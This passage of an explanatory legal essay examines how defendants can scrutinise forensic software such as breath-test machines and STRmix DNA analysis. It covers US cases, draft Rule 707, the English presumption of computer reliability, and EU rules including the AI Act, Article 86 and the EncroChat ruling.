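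The other argument was about precision. Karl Schubert, an expert who had helped review the code, put the margin of error at 10 per cent for a reading of 0.08, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.072 to 0.088. The state had asked the manufacturer for a margin of 0.003. The trial judge considered the reporting of margins a policy question outside the scope of a case about source code.

Defence lawyers gained more from access to code in New Jersey, where they obtained the program behind another breath test, the Alcotest 7110. In *Seeking the Source*, Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues describe an error that arose only when a person's first two breaths gave inconsistent readings and the operator asked for a third. The program should then have used all six readings, two from each breath, but a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data over other data, could make it ignore a low one. As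 many as 5 per cent of defendants might have given a third breath. Testers who could only feed samples into the machine and read the display might easily have missed the error, because they would have needed samples that disagreed in the right way to trigger it.

The New Jersey case also shows how easily even experts can misread an algorithm. The Alcotest averaged its first two measurements, then averaged the result with the third, and so on. This gives the last measurement the most weight; with four measurements, the weights are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Bellovin and colleagues mistakenly write that the first measurement gets the most weight. The court had understood the weighting correctly and saw no problem with it, since the last air to leave the lungs best reflects the alcohol in the blood.

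### Trade secrets, delay and cost

Companies object that disclosure would destroy the value of their software. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, describe a Pennsylvania appeal court that accepted this argument in 2012. It refused to let independent scientists review a DNA program, reasoning that nobody could market the program if it were available for free. But letting a defence expert read the code under a confidentiality order does not make it available for free. Roth adds that a company would keep its other legal protections, including the right to sue anyone who copied its work. Minnesota shows that controlled access is possible but that its terms matter, since a day in Kentucky allows only a limited review.

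Some courts first ask the defence to show a particular need for the code, which is hard to do without having seen it. New York's highest court took this approach in 2022, relying on validation studies even though the developer had taken part in many of them. In an earlier New York case, a federal judge ordered the city's medical examiner to disclose the code of its own DNA program. Concerns about its accuracy then emerged, and the office stopped using it.

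Delay and cost are more serious objections. Six years passed between Underdahl's request and the final ruling, which sent more than 4,000 cases back to the lower courts, according to the Associated Press' *High Court Says Intoxilyzer Is Reliable* (2012). Deciding the question once was still far cheaper than deciding it 4,000 times, and it let the drivers share experts whom few of them could have afforded alone. But in a joint hearing, one poorly prepared challenge can bind thousands of people.

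The best objection to relying on source code comes from the developers of STRmix, who say that in their experience testing finds more errors. But testing can't fully validate a likelihood ratio. A laboratory can check a breath test against a sample with a known amount of alcohol, but Roth quotes two DNA statisticians who point out that a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with, because it expresses uncertainty and depends on the model's assumptions. A study can therefore show that a program rarely implicates the wrong person without revealing that its ratios are ten times too high. In the invented stabbing case described earlier, correcting an error of that size would reduce odds of 10 to 1 to even odds.

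Developers can calculate the right answer by hand for simple samples, but courts need the software most for complicated ones. The defence therefore has good reason to ask for both the test results and the code, starting with the test results because they are easier to examine.

### Would better software make the problem go away?

Garrett and Rudin would rather not have black boxes in court at all. They argue that software people can understand need not be less accurate, as is commonly assumed, and that in criminal justice it can be more accurate. Criminal justice data are full of mistakes, and lawyers and judges can catch those mistakes only if they can follow what the software does with the data. They would therefore presume in favour of "glass box" AI, which people can fully interpret, and make the government justify any exception.

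This is the only proposal here that deals directly with machine-learning systems that nobody can interpret, where disclosing the code would achieve little. It would help less with coding errors. The developers of STRmix understood their model and still missed an error in the code that implemented it, so an interpretable model would need the same testing as any other.

The summary of Roth's chapter refers to five rights for the accused, but the text sets out four principles: safeguards during development and testing, access before trial, a real chance to contest the evidence, and a competent decision in which a human still takes part. The first has the most to offer. Unlike a witness, the same program is used in case after case, so independent experts can test it thoroughly before anyone's liberty depends on it. Roth would make some of this testing a condition of using the program's results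 in court.

Roth's list of what the defence should receive is also more precise than Palmiotto's. It includes the results of every earlier run on the same sample, which would expose a laboratory that tried several settings and reported the most damaging number. Roth also mentions a suggestion that one system's result should not be enough to convict unless a second system supports it. That would help against an ordinary programming error, but not against a mistaken assumption built into both systems.

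### Rule 707 and the English presumption

In US federal courts, an expert witness who relies on AI must show that the method is reliable. The rules are less clear about a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and does not know how it works (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The committee drafted Rule 707 to apply the same reliability requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert.

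The public could comment on the draft from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and some feared the rule would encourage lawyers to do without experts. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth replied that the existing rules already allow this. In May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend the rule for the time being. It rewrote the draft to cover only "artificial intelligence", to require an expert except in exceptional circumstances, and to make the party offering the evidence give notice.

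The committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. The legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposes using the rule against hearsay instead, according to an article abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The committee had thought the hearsay rule was unlikely to apply because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

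Rule 707 would help a defendant only indirectly, even if it passed. The prosecution would have to prove reliability, but the rule would not entitle the defence to the code or a copy of the program. The narrower wording could also fail to cover some conventional software, possibly including STRmix.

England and Wales start from the opposite assumption. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. Roth notes that the prosecution must prove that any information a person supplied to the machine was accurate. This does not help a defendant when the fault is in the program, as it was in the Post Office's Horizon system. A sub-postmaster had to produce evidence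 of a fault in a system that only the Post Office and its supplier could inspect.

The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. The Law Commission had advised repealing the 1984 rule partly because computers were becoming too complex to certify, and simply restoring the rule would bring that problem back. A narrower rule could require the prosecution to produce test results and records of known faults once the defence raises a reasonable doubt about the software, without requiring proof in every case that the computer was sound.

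## Does EU law now give the defence what Palmiotto asked for?

In the 2020 working paper, Palmiotto asked the EU for common standards and procedures for collecting algorithmic evidence, so that the defence could check the evidence against them. EU lawmakers have since adopted a regulation on electronic evidence and the AI Act, but neither provides them. Defendants have gained more from a 2024 court ruling about hacked phones, though that ruling covers only some evidence.

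### Why data protection law is the wrong tool

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs most uses of personal data in the EU, but the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 applies when the authorities investigate or prosecute crime. Article 11 of the Directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. EU or national law can authorise such decisions, with safeguards such as a right to human intervention.

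Palmiotto first objects that evidence is not a decision. A DNA statistic may lead to a conviction, but a judge or jury decides whether to convict. A score for the risk of reoffending comes closer to what Article 11 covers, because it evaluates the person.

The second objection is that suspects have only limited access to information. They can ask to see their personal data, but Article 15 lets states restrict this to protect an investigation or other people's rights. Even a complete answer might not explain the software, because the Directive lacks the GDPR's right to meaningful information about "the logic involved" in an automated decision. Palmiotto thinks this follows from treating transparency as part of privacy, which is easily restricted in a criminal investigation, so rules to protect the defence belong in criminal procedure.

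A later ruling weakens the first objection a little. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that when a German credit agency calculates a person's score for a bank, the calculation is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank would be unable to. A defence lawyer could make much the same argument about a laboratory that produces a result and a criminal court that relies on it.

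That argument would be hard to sustain, because a criminal court hears the statistic alongside other evidence and has to consider the defence's criticisms. Even if the argument succeeded, the defence would gain little, since a trial already provides human intervention. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) would be more useful. The Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. But that ruling depends on the GDPR's right to information about the logic of automated decisions, which the Directive lacks.

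In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) describes how authorities can take advantage of the focus on fully automated decisions. The British Home Office used an algorithm that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. When campaigners challenged the algorithm, the Home Office replied that it only allocated applications and did not decide them.

### Evidence from companies abroad

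In 2018, the European Commission proposed letting authorities in one EU country order a service provider in another to hand over data directly. Suppose investigators in Tea's case order Amazon to produce her Alexa records. An employee searches the company's systems and exports the result. If the export converts the times wrongly, the police have no original to compare it with, and the defence has only what the police received.

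Palmiotto calls this "a chain of (blind) trust", in which the police trust the company and the defence has to trust both. An EU-funded research project had already recommended common rules for collecting and preserving digital evidence, but the Commission's proposals contained no technical standards. A suspect could challenge whether the order was lawful, necessary and proportionate, but Palmiotto could not see how they would challenge the data.

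Electronic evidence matters in 85 per cent of criminal investigations, and in 65 per cent of cases it originates in a different EU country, according to VATupdate's *Electronic evidence new rules to speed up cross border criminal investigations* (2023), which summarises a European Parliament notice. The final law, Regulation 2023/1543, applies from 18 August 2026. It improves on the proposal in some ways. A suspect or their lawyer can ask for an order, which could help someone whose alibi is on a foreign server. For more sensitive kinds of data, the authorities in the provider's country usually receive notice and can object on fundamental rights grounds.

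The chain of trust remains, however. The Regulation sets up a common IT system for sending orders and data, and requires courts to respect the rights of the defence when they assess the evidence. But it sets no forensic standard for the search that produces the data, and a secure connection that protects a file on its way to the police can't correct a search that missed half the records. Although Palmiotto accepted that these proposals were too narrow to harmonise the handling of digital evidence across Europe, she thought they might be a missed opportunity. The final text is not much better on this point.

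### Which forensic tools does the AI Act cover?

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places duties on the providers and users of systems it classes as high-risk. The duties include risk management, technical documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses relevant to criminal justice. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* analyses its section on law enforcement. The Act covers facial recognition separately, under biometrics. The list covers some of the tools discussed so far better than others.

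| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition on recorded camera footage | Yes | The Act lists remote biometric identification |
| Software that evaluates the reliability of evidence | Yes | Listed under law enforcement |
| Software that profiles a suspect | Yes | Listed under law enforcement |
| Software that searches large data sets for links between crimes | Usually not | Lawmakers removed "crime analytics" from the list |
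| Deepfake detectors | Probably not | Lawmakers removed them too, although checking whether a video is genuine looks a lot like evaluating its reliability |
| DNA software such as STRmix | Unclear | It may not count as AI, and no category clearly fits |
| Breath-test machines, EnCase and Exodus | Almost certainly not | They are conventional software |

STRmix is a difficult case because the Act defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output. STRmix draws statistical inferences, but it follows a model its developers wrote. Even if it is AI, calculating a likelihood ratio may not count as evaluating the reliability of evidence. The high-risk rules may therefore not cover DNA software and breath tests, where the faults in this field are best documented.

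The European Police Chiefs had objected to classing whole areas of police software as high-risk. They argued that tools for recognising speech or sorting images spare analysts repetitive work and gruesome material, that the tools process data the police have already seized, and that trained officers check the results. *A Typology* replies that officers can rely too heavily on such tools, that the training data may be biased, and that the output can become evidence. One of its examples is a transcription program that handles some dialects badly. Transcription is one of the easier cases for the defence, because the recording still exists and anyone who speaks the dialect can listen to it. A claimed link between two suspects, drawn from millions of records, is much harder to check.

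A provider can also decide that a listed system is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people, but the provider must document this assessment and register the system. Lawmakers excluded from the high-risk category tools that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 59 High-risk AI systems in law enforcement*). The output of such a tool could still become evidence if a tax inquiry led to a fraud prosecution.

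### Who gets the information?

In the same recital, lawmakers acknowledged that suspects have difficulty getting meaningful information about AI tools and challenging their results in court. A recital explains a law's purpose but creates no rights, and the Act's articles do little to help suspects with either problem.

The provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for the deployer, the organisation using the system, which in a criminal case would usually be the police or a laboratory. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, they request them from the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. None of these provisions gives the accused a right to the documents. The Act does require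 deployers to tell people about the use of some high-risk systems, but for law enforcement it refers to the Law Enforcement Directive, including its restrictions.

The accused could still benefit indirectly. The instructions for a high-risk system must describe its accuracy and known limitations, and the police will have a copy. A defence lawyer could ask for that copy under ordinary disclosure rules. The instructions might show that the police had used the system on images or samples it could not handle, though they wouldn't reveal an error the company had missed.

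Article 86 of the Act is the only provision that looks like a right for the accused. It lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that significantly affects them if the deployer based that decision on a high-risk system's output, according to the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. EU or national law can make exceptions.

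Article 86 has the same problem as the Directive. If a laboratory uses the system and a court convicts, the laboratory is the deployer but the court takes the decision. The article would fit better if the police ran a facial recognition program and arrested someone because of the result. Even then, the police could satisfy it by explaining that the program had identified the suspect in the footage and that an officer had agreed. The suspect would know why the police arrested them but could not tell whether the program was right.

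### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes, including a delay, and lawmakers adopted them in July 2026. The duties for the systems in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027.

One reason is that the technical standards are not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, only in October 2026. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in July.

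Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not list it among the provisions with a later date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A lawyer could argue that Article 86 already covers systems listed in Annex III, but the more natural reading is that it does not yet cover any system.

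Systems already on the market have longer to comply. A company that sells the first unit of a facial recognition system in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, such as the police, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A defendant could therefore face evidence from a non-compliant system nearly ten years after Palmiotto's chapter came out.

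Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues by contrast that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only bought time. A company could well find the Act's duties excessive even though they do little for a defendant who has to dispute a particular result, because most of them concern what the provider must do before selling a system.

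### What courts have done instead

In *Preserving Procedural Fairness in The AI Era* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Palmiotto describes how national judges filled the gap before the AI Act. The Dutch Council of State required authorities to publish the data and assumptions behind a system they used for environmental permits. In a case about software for detecting tax fraud, the Slovak Constitutional Court ruled that intellectual property could not justify withholding information people needed to defend themselves.

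Palmiotto expected the Act to restrict this activism. EU law takes precedence over national law, so national judges would have to follow the Act or refer questions about it to the EU Court of Justice. This worry seems overstated for criminal evidence, because the Act mainly regulates the sale and use of AI systems and does not govern disclosure to the defence or the admission of evidence in criminal courts. Palmiotto was also writing about a draft that had no equivalent of Article 86.

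The prediction that national judges and the EU Court of Justice would work these questions out together has held up better, though under a different law. French investigators hacked the EncroChat phone network in 2020 and refused to reveal how, citing national defence. German prosecutors obtained the data through European Investigation Orders, which authorities use to request evidence from another EU country. A Berlin court asked the Court of Justice whether obtaining the data this way was lawful.

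In its EncroChat ruling, *M.N.* (C-670/22, 2024), the Court held that a criminal court must disregard evidence at trial if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. The Court did not require prosecutors to verify the data before requesting them, because they could not check the integrity of evidence they did not yet have.

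For a defendant, this is stronger than the Strasbourg case law, which leaves admissibility to national courts and lets other safeguards make up for secrecy. It also suits software well. The Court of Justice had developed the principle in *Steffensen* (2003), where a manufacturer had lost the chance of a second opinion on laboratory tests of food. The Court was concerned about evidence from a technical field that judges do not know, and a DNA statistic produced by software fits that description at least as well as a food test does.

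The ruling leaves open what it means to comment effectively. A defendant who receives the messages can say that someone else wrote them, but the defence may need the raw data and a description of the method to argue that the hack lost or altered some of them. National courts have to decide how much disclosure is enough.

The ruling also applies only to evidence within the scope of EU law. In the invented stabbing case, a local laboratory analysed the knife, so there was no investigation order. The defence could rely on a 2012 EU directive that entitles suspects to see the material evidence the authorities hold. That would include the laboratory's report but not code that only the company has.

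Cases like this help explain why Palmiotto, in the 2023 thesis, argues for reform of national criminal law and human rights law as well as EU law. The thesis describes how software companies bring commercial interests into trials, experts become more important, and much of the testing of evidence moves outside the courtroom, without the parties. The Slovak judges' practical answer to the first of these changes was that public authorities should secure access to information about a system when they buy it. A police laboratory could do the same by refusing to buy DNA software unless the company agrees to let defence experts examine it.
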